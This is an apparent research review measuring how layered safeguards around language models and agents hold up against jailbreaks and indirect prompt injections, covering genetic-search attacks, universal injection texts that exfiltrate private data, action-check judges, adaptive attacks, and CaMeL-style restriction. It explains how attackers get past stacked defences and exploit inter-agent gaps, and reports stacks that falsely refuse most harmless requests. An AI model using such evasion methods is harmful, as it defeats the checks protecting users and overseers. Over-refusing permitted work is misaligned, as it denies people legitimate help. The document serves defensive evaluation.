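In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) test whether the layers around a language model fail on different inputs. Developers commonly justify stacking safeguards by assuming that they do, but Alotaibi and Ahmed say that no one had measured this for any pair of safeguards. Their main target is Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with seven billion parameters and weak refusal training. They chose a weak model because correlations between failures can be measured only if the layers sometimes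 fail.

They put seven safeguards around it:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds very improbable
- a token-anomaly filter, which looks for odd-looking text without using a model
- a guard model with eight billion parameters, which checks both prompts and responses
- two probes, simple classifiers that read the target model's internal activity at a middle and an early stage of processing
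- a refusal prompt, which is a standing instruction that makes refusals more likely
- an aggregator, which answers several slightly altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority on whether to refuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the two filters and the two probes to block about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

The attacks covered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The main attacker was a genetic search, which improves a population of candidate prompts over many rounds. It typically tried 720 candidates per request. Its setup specified which defence was in place, and it could check candidates against that defence and read the probabilities the target assigned to possible answers. Real users of a commercial chatbot have much less access. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search three times from different random starting points,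 for 300 attempts per defence. A language model then graded whether the answers were harmful.

They also used a second attacker, a language model that wrote and revised prompts but tried only 24 candidates per request. The table gives both attackers' success rates against each safeguard alone.

| Safeguard | Genetic search, about 720 candidates | Language-model attacker, 24 candidates |
|---|---|---|
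| None | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Refusal prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Early probe | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Middle probe | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Aggregator | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the genetic search. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. The searches against defended models started from prompts already developed against the undefended model, so they had more search time. This is why a defended model can have a slightly higher figure than the undefended one even if its safeguard did no harm.

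Two layers that did well in easier tests blocked none of the prompts from the genetic search. The middle probe had blocked 89% of undisguised harmful requests, and the likelihood filter had blocked every prompt in a test that reused an older attack unchanged. A layer's pass probability can therefore be 0 for one kind of attack and 1 for another.

### Whether the same requests are vulnerable

For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which of the 100 requests the attacker got answered. The attacker prepared separate prompts for each safeguard, so the comparison shows whether the same requests are vulnerable under both, but not whether one prompt would defeat both.

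Among the fifteen pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared separate runs against the model with no safeguard, and the results of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62. The attack tends to succeed on the same requests each time, with or without a safeguard, so the φ values are not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

Five pairs of layers exceeded the baseline of 0.62, by at most 0.026. The three comparisons behind that baseline differed by up to 0.094, so the experiment can't distinguish any pair from two runs against no defence. No pair had exceeded the baseline until the third run. The layers clearly don't fail independently, but there is no good evidence that any two of them share a particular blind spot.

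Most of the correlation seems to come from requests that are easy for the attacker, which correspond to the hard cases in the older theory because they are the ones on which the defender fails. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average φ for these fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A statistical model in which the layers shared nothing except the difficulty of the requests predicted an average φ of 0.487.

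The pairs that include the guard model had much lower correlations, from 0.01 to 0.11. These values don't show that the guard is independent of the other layers, because φ cannot be high when two layers have very different pass probabilities. The guard and the likelihood filter had pass probabilities of 0.03 and 0.72, so even if every request that beat the guard also beat the filter, φ would be only 0.11 (own arithmetic), which is the value Alotaibi and Ahmed measured.

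### Whether layers fail on the same prompt

In a real stack, every layer faces the same attack, so the joint-failure formula requires correlations measured on shared prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one round of searches, 100 for each safeguard and 100 for the undefended model, and tested every safeguard on all of them.

Of the 800 attacks, the guard model blocked 786, the middle probe 30, the token-anomaly filter 7, and the likelihood filter and the early probe none. Because the last two blocked nothing, both let through exactly the attacks that would have worked without them, which gave them a φ of 1 with each other. A φ of 1 would normally suggest that two mechanisms have identical flaws. Alotaibi and Ahmed sensibly recommend including the undefended model in any test of this kind, because otherwise it is easy to mistake two inactive layers for two closely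 related ones.

In the race model, an attacker has to put some effort into every layer. In this experiment, however, prompts developed against one safeguard worked almost as well on the others. Excluding the guard model, the average attack success rate was 0.717 on the safeguard that the attacker had prepared for and 0.695 on the rest. Four of the seven layers required almost no adaptation, so they added almost nothing to the attacker's work.

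### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked all seven safeguards together. The attack success rate was 0.023, compared with 0.030 for the guard model alone. This difference is too small to be meaningful at this sample size, so they also tested the other six safeguards without the guard model.

| Six layers without the guard model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Multiplication rule (own arithmetic) | 0.14 |
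| Requests on which all six layers failed in separate tests | 0.47 |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 0.57 |
| Best single layer, the aggregator | 0.65 |

The multiplication rule is badly wrong here. The second row is a more careful estimate, because it is based on which requests each layer failed on, but it still overestimates the benefit of stacking. It predicts that six layers would reduce the attack success rate by 0.174 compared with the best single layer, but the actual reduction was 0.074. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of layers, and none did better than its stronger layer alone.

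They attribute the gap between the separate tests and the assembled stack to interactions between layers. Chance may be a simpler explanation for much of it. A search can fail on a request through bad luck, and the estimate from separate tests counts a request only if every search succeeded. If two runs against the undefended model each have a success rate of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.62, the joint-failure formula gives 0.67 as the share of requests on which both succeed. That is 0.07 below either run's success rate, though there are no layers to interact (own arithmetic). The gaps for the four pairs were between 0.067 and 0.087. With six separate searches, bad luck has more chances to lower the estimate.

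Under either explanation, testing each defence separately makes the stack look safer than it is against an attacker who targets all of it, so developers have to attack the full stack themselves.

### False refusals add up

Layers also refuse harmless requests, and here a developer wants the opposite pattern, in which two layers wrongly refuse the same requests and the second adds no new false refusals. If each of three layers refuses 5% of harmless requests, together they refuse about 14% if the refusals are independent and 5% if they overlap completely (own arithmetic).

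Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. The undefended model refused 8% of them, the guard model and the middle probe 26% each, and the refusal prompt 39%. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one of them. The figure would have been 81% if the refusals had been independent, so the safeguards tended to refuse the same requests, which kept the total lower.

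When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the assembled stack, it refused 83% of requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. This is probably because the refusal prompt and the aggregator change how the model answers instead of just blocking requests, and together they produce refusals that neither causes alone. Unlike the gap for attacks, which chance might explain, this gap can't be due to chance, because no search was involved and all three runs gave the same result.

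Adding six layers to the guard model reduced the attack success rate from 0.030 to 0.023, which may be no real change, and raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. On 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a test set designed to provoke false refusals, the guard model alone refused 35% and the full stack refused 99.5%. Ordinary users mostly ask less suspicious-looking questions, so the defences should refuse them much less often, but a biologist or a security researcher might well ask questions like those in OR-Bench.

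### A different attacker reverses the ranking

The guard model let through 19% of attacks from the language-model attacker, compared with 3% from the genetic search, even though the language-model attacker tried a thirtieth as many candidates. The guard usually flagged prompts from the genetic search as jailbreak attempts, but the language-model attacker found wordings that the guard classified as harmless.

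With no safeguard, the second attacker's success rate was 0.22, and the guard reduced it by only about an eighth (own arithmetic). Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that the guard still stops most of this attacker's attempts, but most would have failed without it. The refusal prompt, which had been useless against the genetic search, reduced the success rate to 0.07. The second attacker had a small budget, so it is hard to know whether the refusal prompt would still work against a longer attack.

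A real attacker can try both methods. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's counts, at least one of the two methods succeeded in 76% of attempts against the undefended model, 76% against the refusal prompt, 69% against the aggregator and 21% against the guard model (own arithmetic). The guard is clearly the most valuable of these layers against an attacker who can switch methods, but it lets through seven times as many attacks as it did when tested against the genetic search alone.

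### A target that refuses more readily

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, another open model from 2023, with stronger refusal training. The genetic search succeeded on 15% of requests with no safeguard and 1% with the guard model. The seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attempts, but it also refused all 500 harmless requests, so the result does not show that it can distinguish attacks from harmless use. Even without safeguards, Llama-2 refused half of the 100 matched harmless requests.

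Without the guard, the six other layers let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with 1.3% predicted from separate tests and 5.3% for the refusal prompt alone. On Vicuna, the same six layers had done somewhat better than the best single layer, but on Llama-2 stacking them produced no improvement. The correlations were too unstable to interpret because so few attacks succeeded.

Counting blocked prompts can lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts and the token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but the filter stopped more attacks that would otherwise have worked. Almost everything the probe blocked would have failed anyway, so its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model.

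In the same experiment, prompts developed against the aggregator succeeded 42% of the time on Llama-2 with no safeguards, while prompts developed against the undefended model itself succeeded only 15% of the time. The 15% figure therefore understates what even this attacker could do.

### Where the effort belongs

In Atkinson and Kress's equilibrium, both sides divide their effort in proportion to each layer's chance of stopping an attack. The share of otherwise successful attacks that each layer removed can stand in for that chance. Against the genetic search, the guard model would then get 89% of the effort, the aggregator 11% and the refusal prompt nothing. Against the language-model attacker, the refusal prompt would get about 70%, and the other two would split the rest (own arithmetic). These shares are only illustrative, because the formula requires pass probabilities measured when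 both sides are already dividing their effort optimally.

Both calculations favour concentrating on layers that block attacks, which is consistent with the race model. But the best layer depends on the attacker, so a developer who divides a budget based on tests with one kind of attack may strengthen the wrong layer. The calculations also leave out false refusals, which are a serious problem, especially for the refusal prompt.

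A developer might still keep a weak layer if it has few drawbacks. The likelihood filter caused no additional false refusals on the 100 matched requests and stopped the reused attack completely, so it could be useful against people who copy old jailbreaks from the internet, but the guard model in this stack also stopped that attack. A layer is worth keeping if it stops attacks that the rest of the stack would miss, which the developer can check by testing the stack with and without it.

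### How far the results extend

Vicuna and Llama-2 are small and, by 2026 standards, very old. Commercial developers train their safeguards for the systems they protect, while Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled theirs from published methods. The study covers only single prompts, not long conversations or prompt injections. It also tests only one order of layers, and a different order could give different results because some layers change the input to later ones.

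The grading was noisy. When the grading model judged the same answer twice, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of cases. A second grading model agreed with it on 79%, 78% and 87% of samples from the three runs. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers by hand, mostly difficult ones, and counted 494 successful attacks where the automated process had counted 402. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 0.74 and 0.03, but they could easily affect comparisons among the weaker layers. When the researchers substituted the human labels, the baseline correlation fell slightly to 0.594 and no pair exceeded it, so the main conclusion about pairs still held.

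The correlation measurements would be hard to repeat on a strong commercial system. If two layers each have a pass probability of 1% and fail independently, a developer needs about 100,000 test attacks to see ten that pass both. If their failures are correlated with a φ of 0.43, about 2,300 would be enough (own arithmetic). A company can run tests on this scale, but outside researchers may lose their accounts before they finish. The test attacks would also need to be strong, because weak ones would mostly show that both layers stop weak attacks.

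No one seems to have published a replication on a 2026 model yet. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, evaluate combinations of defences more broadly. They first discard those that make the model much less useful, then test the rest against attacks, within each stage of the system and across stages. This filter is a reasonable way to limit false refusals, but it might have removed Alotaibi and Ahmed's refusal prompt, with its 39% false refusals, before anyone discovered that it was the best layer against their second attacker. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) considers correlated failures in checks on an agent's actions, a different kind of layer.

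## Measurements of layered defences for agents

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the attacker could try hundreds of prompts and keep the ones that worked. Someone who hides an instruction in an email usually gets no such feedback. They may never learn whether the victim's agent read the email, and they don't choose what the victim asks the agent to do. But they can send the same text to thousands of people. Their reward depends on the agent's permissions, since an agent that can only read a calendar can't transfer money.

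### One text for many victims

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind models this attacker. The attacker wants the agent to send them a private detail they don't know, such as the user's passport number. So they invent many conversations, each containing a different passport number, and search for one text that works on as many of them as possible. The researchers then test that text on conversations not used in the search. The attack success rate in these tests is roughly the share of victims on whom a single planted text would work, if the attacker has guessed the kind of request the victim will make.

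This attacker can test texts on their own copy of the agent, where they see every reply, and then needs to send each victim only one message. It makes sense to concentrate on developing one good text and then spread it widely, although the developer can more easily notice and block a text sent to thousands of people. In every scenario tested on a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with no injection defences, at least one of three automated methods found a text that worked in more than 70% of test conversations. Developing a highly successful text cost less than $10. Google's public product has further safeguards, which these tests left out.

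The injection attacker's search is harder than a jailbreaker's in one respect, because it must produce one particular tool call with the right details, while many different answers may satisfy a jailbreaker. Shi and colleagues found it difficult to score near misses, so failed attempts did little to guide the search. Password reset tokens, which averaged 65 characters, were harder to steal than passport numbers.

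An attack's success also depends on how much the user's request leaves for the agent to decide. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections to suit the defence, groups banking tasks on this basis. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open-ended tasks, 23.2% on the middle group and 13.9% on fully specified tasks. An attacker who could choose victims would look for people who delegate freely to agents with useful permissions. Most attackers can't identify these people in advance, which is another reason to send the text widely.

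### Checks on proposed actions

If an injection gets past the model, the next safeguard is a check on the action that the agent proposes. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and asks whether different checks miss the same actions. The study uses 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a check should block. One check compares the text of the action with 174 fixed patterns. The other four are judges, language models that read the action and give a verdict. No attacker adapted to any of these checks.

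| Pair of checks | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The multiplication rule predicts the joint misses of the rule layer and a judge well, but underestimates those of two judges by a factor of almost five. With these rates, the joint-failure formula gives a φ of 0.43 for the two judges and about −0.02 for the mixed pair (own arithmetic). The rule layer alone is slightly worse than a judge, but adding it to a judge works much better than adding a second judge. The mixed pair let through 7 harmful actions, compared with 29 for the two judges.

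### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses such results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, all of the same typical quality, that would produce the measured joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

For two layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions, n is ln(0.01)/ln(0.1) = 2 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For the two judges in the table, both separate rates are 10.5%, so the geometric mean is 10.5% too, and

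n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 2.96/2.25 ≈ 1.3,

with the minus signs cancelling. Adding the second judge achieved about a third of what an independent layer of the same quality would have. The rule layer and its partner come to 2.06, and the excess over 2 is small enough to be chance.

The other pairs follow the same pattern. Any two judges were worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, while the rule layer and any judge were worth between 1.80 and 2.13. Using judges from different companies helped little. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek to the three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, pairing it with any of them was worth between 1.31 and 1.43 layers.

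These figures count a verdict of "review", which passes the action to a person, as a catch. That is reasonable only if someone is there to review it. One judge gave this verdict on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and its miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8% if "review" counts as a miss. Under that stricter rule, two judges are equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers, and all four are equivalent to 1.65. One judge combined with the rule layer, a set of text patterns, is equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09, more than all four judges.

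The measure can mislead when the layers differ greatly in quality. Suppose one layer misses 5% of harmful actions and another misses 50%, including all those the first misses. The weaker layer adds nothing, yet n is 1.6 (own arithmetic). Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value for each pair, which was below 1.1 for the rule pairs under the stricter rule.

### What an extra check adds

Yang also counted how many harmful actions a fourth layer would catch after three judges had all missed them. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, the test added either the rule layer or the fourth judge. With "review" counted as a miss, the rule layer caught between 17 and 28 of these actions, and the fourth judge caught between 0 and 13.

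Improving one layer can also add nothing to the combined defence. A pack of extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter count, but caught no action that any set of three judges had missed. Almost all of its gains were on actions that all four judges already caught, so the rule layer's separate miss rate overstated the pack's value. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions by itself, still made nine additional catches across the four sets of three judges.

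### How stable the miss rates are

Individual judges' miss rates changed a lot with the version of the model. One judge missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, but an earlier version of the same model, which Yang tested under slightly different conditions, missed only 21. The earlier version also objected to 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for the later one. But pairs of judges in the repeat test were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers under the stricter count, and the rule pairs 1.88 to 2.18.

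The rule layer's miss rate depended heavily on the kind of action. It missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of the three collections, but its developers had tuned it on one of these and patched it using the other. In the third collection, which covers areas such as cloud identity and databases, it missed 52.9%. All three collections came from the same project. On 558 risky scripts collected by another team, the rule layer missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73% (own arithmetic). When the rule layer was paired with a judge, their misses on these scripts were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

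Yang detected no correlation between the rule layer and the judges but does not claim that they are independent, because the ranges of uncertainty were too wide. The study also included no attackers trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rule layer's patterns can write an action that matches none of them. If that rewording made no difference to the judge, the miss rate for the pair in the table would rise about eightfold, from 1.3% to 10.5% (own arithmetic).

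### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections by adapting the attack to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

Two of these defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, banking, chat and travel tools, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the standard attacks succeeded 2% of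 the time and the adaptive search 96%.

Detectors did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and the search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. They report that attacks also got through combinations of several detectors, but give no success rate. This is what one would expect if detectors share weaknesses, as Yang's judges do. These detectors may, because three of the four are similar small classifiers trained on known attacks and harmless prompts.

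The attacker in the detector tests saw whether the detector had flagged each attempt and how confident it was. This feedback makes layer-by-layer search short. A victim's system wouldn't send it to a stranger, but an attacker can get it by running a copy of any publicly available detector. Keeping a defence secret helped somewhat in one case, that of MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions in the two runs. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

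These rates also don't predict how often an attacker with limited resources would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and they did not measure how much effort that takes. Human testers in a competition also broke every defence they tried.

### Training and a warning together

Google DeepMind's tests show how much a fixed set of attacks can overstate a model's robustness. The company trained Gemini 2.5 on injections that had worked against earlier versions. One set of injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. When Shi and colleagues searched for new injections against Gemini 2.5, the most successful one extracted the passport number in 53.6% of test conversations when delivered by email and 94.6% when delivered by calendar invitation.

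They then added a second defence, a warning to the model not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text. The table gives the results of the strongest search in the calendar scenario.

| Model | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, trained on injections | 94.6% | 6.2% |

If the training and the warning acted independently, about 10.2% of attacks should get past both (own arithmetic). The measured rate was lower, at 6.2%, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack did much worse than the multiplication rule predicted. This may be because the company used the same warning to produce the good answers in Gemini 2.5's training data, which could have taught the model to follow it more closely. But the test covered only one scenario and one type of search, and the two models differ in other ways, so the improvement over independence may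 not be real.

A 6.2% success rate is low against a single victim, but an attacker can try the same text on many. If the outcomes are independent, the text has about a 96% chance of working on at least one of 50 victims (own arithmetic). The warning also has a drawback, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning works better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one tool call, than it would against longer attacks.

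Adding another detector may not be worthwhile even when it appears to stop every attack. In *AutoDojo*, the standard attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence, and adding PIGuard reduced this to 0.0%. But PIGuard also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

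### Restricting what an injection can reach

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, limits what a malicious instruction can do once a model has read it, whereas a detector tries to recognise the instruction. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a group chat and tell him that the meeting is at three.

1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the chat. It writes a short program that reads the chat, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
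2. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the chat and returns the address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy, which might forbid sending messages to an address taken from an untrusted source.

An instruction hidden in the chat can't make this agent pay anyone, because the program contains no payment and the chat can't add one. The instruction might still replace Bob's address with the attacker's. The policy in step 4 would block this substitution, but it would also block the legitimate task, because Bob's real address comes from the same chat.

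CaMeL protects only against attacks by outsiders. It treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no defence against a user attempting a jailbreak.

### Security and usefulness under CaMeL

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reruns CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compares it with Randori, the paper's own agent, which also tracks where data came from. The 16 user tasks and 9 injections make 144 pairs. In 97 of these, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the program for the user's task would never contain, so about two-thirds of the attacks should fail however well the attacker words them.

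The table shows how many attacked runs ended in a successful attack and what share of tasks the agent completed when not attacked. It includes only runs that finished. The totals were calculated for this report.

| System | GPT-5.2: successful attacks | GPT-5.2: tasks completed | MiMo-v2.5: successful attacks | MiMo-v2.5: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 1 of 240 | 66.7% | 4 of 382 | 70.8% |
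| CaMeL with policies | 0 of 231 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |
| Randori | 2 of 432 | 75.0% | 0 of 432 | 64.6% |

Separating the planner from the untrusted text provided most of the security. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. With only 16 tasks, each completion rate has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points or more. However, Garby and colleagues cite a similar loss in another system, TypeGuard, which makes the effect more believable. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's chat suite without policies and 8 with them.

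Randori avoids much of this loss by letting the planner mark particular pieces of untrusted data as acceptable before seeing them. Both successful attacks on it, which were repeats of the same pair, used this permission. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. Tracking where data came from can't prevent this, because the user did ask the agent to follow the instructions in the file. According to Garby and colleagues, a similar handful of cases remained in evaluations of CaMeL and other systems of this type.

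They also found flaws in CaMeL's tracking. For example, when a policy blocks an action, CaMeL tries again using code that it doesn't track. An attacker could use many such retries to learn a secret a little at a time.

### Whether restriction changes the attacker's problem more

Attackers can improve their chance of getting past a detector by working more on their wording, and Nasr and colleagues show that enough work usually succeeds. Under CaMeL, this work achieves nothing unless the user's request already calls for the tools the attacker needs. The attacker has to find users who make such requests or find a flaw in the interpreter, which requires a different skill. In the race model, layers are most valuable when they force the attacker to do different kinds of work.

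If an adaptive attacker won all 47 banking pairs in which the program contains the necessary steps, and the developer used no policies, the success rate would be 33% (own arithmetic). Nasr and colleagues found rates of 71% or more against the detectors they tested, but the tests differ too much for a close comparison. The rate could also exceed 33%, because two attacks on CaMeL succeeded among the pairs that were supposed to be impossible. In both, the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named.

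AgentDojo's injections also weren't written to defeat CaMeL, so the near-zero rates in the table could rise against an attacker who adapts. But the argument that an injection can't add steps to the program doesn't depend on those rates, so it is a better reason for confidence than a detector's score on known attacks. Restricting permissions seems to change the attacker's problem more than adding another detector would. The main obstacle is that the agent completes less useful work, at least under policies as strict as CaMeL's.

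Nikolaou and colleagues propose CaMeLoT, which checks the whole program before any tool runs. For instance, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks that step, CaMeLoT shows the planner which path breaks the rule, and the planner can add a request for approval. Under CaMeL alone, the agent might do most of the task before the policy stopped it. CaMeLoT's analysis is deliberately cautious about loops, so it may reject some safe programs. CaMeL's checks still run afterwards, because some facts are known only when the agent acts.

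### Several protected agents

Many systems now divide a task among several agents, and an attack can pass from one agent to another even when each is protected separately. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent reads a database, another sends messages and a third coordinates them, each protected by CaMeL. An injection in the database could not change the database agent's program or the coordinator's. But the coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The messaging agent then sent the data to the attacker as well as to the intended recipient.

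The multi-CaMeL defence passes instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planner never receives the untrusted text. The tests used a multi-agent version of AgentDojo and five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each model in each set-up.

| Protection | Average attack success | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 36.1% | 24.6% | 0.0% |
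| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents used the gap between them. The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is small, but these were standard attacks that nobody had designed to exploit the gap. An attacker who knew about the gap would target it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the gap exists in any such hierarchy with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data, if users can make fairly ordinary combinations of requests. Untrusted data can still influence which of the planned steps multi-CaMeL takes, though it can't add new ones.

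Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents. Putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. None of these tests used security policies, which caused the largest losses in the banking tests. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so in the benchmark CaMeL made that model less useful without making it more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 needs no protection, since stronger attacks might still succeed.

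## What a successful attack costs and yields in benchmarks

A stronger attack might get past GPT-5.5. How worrying that is depends partly on the resources the attack would require, which a success rate alone doesn't measure.

Attack success rates can rank models in the wrong order when attackers get different numbers of tries per request. Suppose one team gets past a model's safeguards on 40% of requests with 5 tries each, and another team gets past a second model's safeguards on 60% of requests with 100 tries each. If tries are independent and all requests are equally hard, each try succeeds 9.7% of the time against the first model and 0.9% of the time against the second (own arithmetic). The first model is then about ten times easier to break per try, even though the attack on it succeeded on a smaller share of requests.

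### Cost per success

The expected cost per success is the attacker's average spending per request divided by the success rate. The average includes requests where the attack failed, because the attacker pays for those too. If an attack costs $2 per request on average and succeeds half the time, each success costs $4. If the developer then adds a safeguard that raises average spending to $10 per request and cuts the success rate to 5%, each success costs $200.

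The ratio of defended to undefended cost measures how much the safeguard raises the attacker's costs, here by a factor of 200/4 = 50. Success rates alone would show a tenfold improvement but not the fivefold rise in spending.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reason about where a conversation is heading before it replies. They tested it with seven attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. The average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% under the best rival defence. If attackers put the same effort into each request, the new defence would multiply the effort per success by 5.2, and the rival would multiply it by 2.4 (own arithmetic). The true ratios are probably higher, because attackers who stop at the first success put more effort into each request when fewer runs end early. Miah and colleagues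 report that their defence significantly raises the effort needed per success. The model also answered 93.3% of requests in tests of false refusals.

Cost per success is an average over requests. An attacker who would accept any answer can use it to plan, but it is a poor guide for one who needs a particular answer, because every attempt at that request may fail.

### Equal limits on calls to the target

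Researchers can also make attacks comparable by giving them all the same budget. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 11 published attacks the same number of calls to the target model on each of 200 harmful requests. With 5 calls per request against Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that uses a second language model to guide its search succeeded on 60.5% of requests, and one that tries random variations succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls per request, the guided attack succeeded on 91.5% and the random one on 96.0%.

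The table shows the success rate within 100 calls for three of the attacks. The figures in brackets are the average number of calls to the target per success, calculated for this report.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 96.0% (29) | 54.5% (118) |
| Guided search | 91.5% (18) | 85.0% (32) |
| Rewriting by a second model | 99.0% (2.5) | 98.5% (3.9) |

Random variation succeeds more often than guided search on Llama but needs about 60% more calls for each success. However, it makes no calls to a second model, so it could still use fewer resources overall. He et al. found that no attack with its own language model needed the fewest calls to both that model and the target. The rewriting attack needs very few calls to the target partly because it may call its own model many times before sending the target anything.

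He et al. chose calls to the target as the common budget because every attack on a closed model needs them, outsiders can count them, and too many can get an account banned. This measure suits an attacker with three accounts and a computer that can run a small open model. The attacker can do most of the work on that computer, where the developer can't see it. However, the main results come from older targets, and the study used a guard model to judge which attacks had succeeded.

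Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, try to include the risk of detection in the score itself. A success on the first call scores 1. A success after K more calls scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where N is the largest number of extra calls allowed. On Vicuna, an older open model, a 20-call attack succeeded on 17% of requests and a single-call attack on 16.2%. After the discount, the 20-call attack scored only 13.6%, so the order reversed. The same happened on a second model. These gaps are small for tests with about 100 requests.

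The size of the penalty is also arbitrary. The 20-call attack lost 20% of its score, while an attack with a limit of 250 steps lost about 15%. The penalty therefore seems to depend on how much of its own limit an attack used, which is a poor guide to the risk of detection. A simpler approach would be to assume a fixed chance of a ban on each call. If that chance is 1%, an attacker has a 96% chance of making 4 calls without a ban and a 37% chance of making 100 (own arithmetic).

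### Success against computing spent

Computing power may be the tightest limit for an attacker who rents computers. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count the arithmetic operations each attack requires and plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computing used. They also compare how much computing it takes to succeed on half the requests. They ran three attacks on open models of at most 8 billion parameters, with up to ten queries per request.

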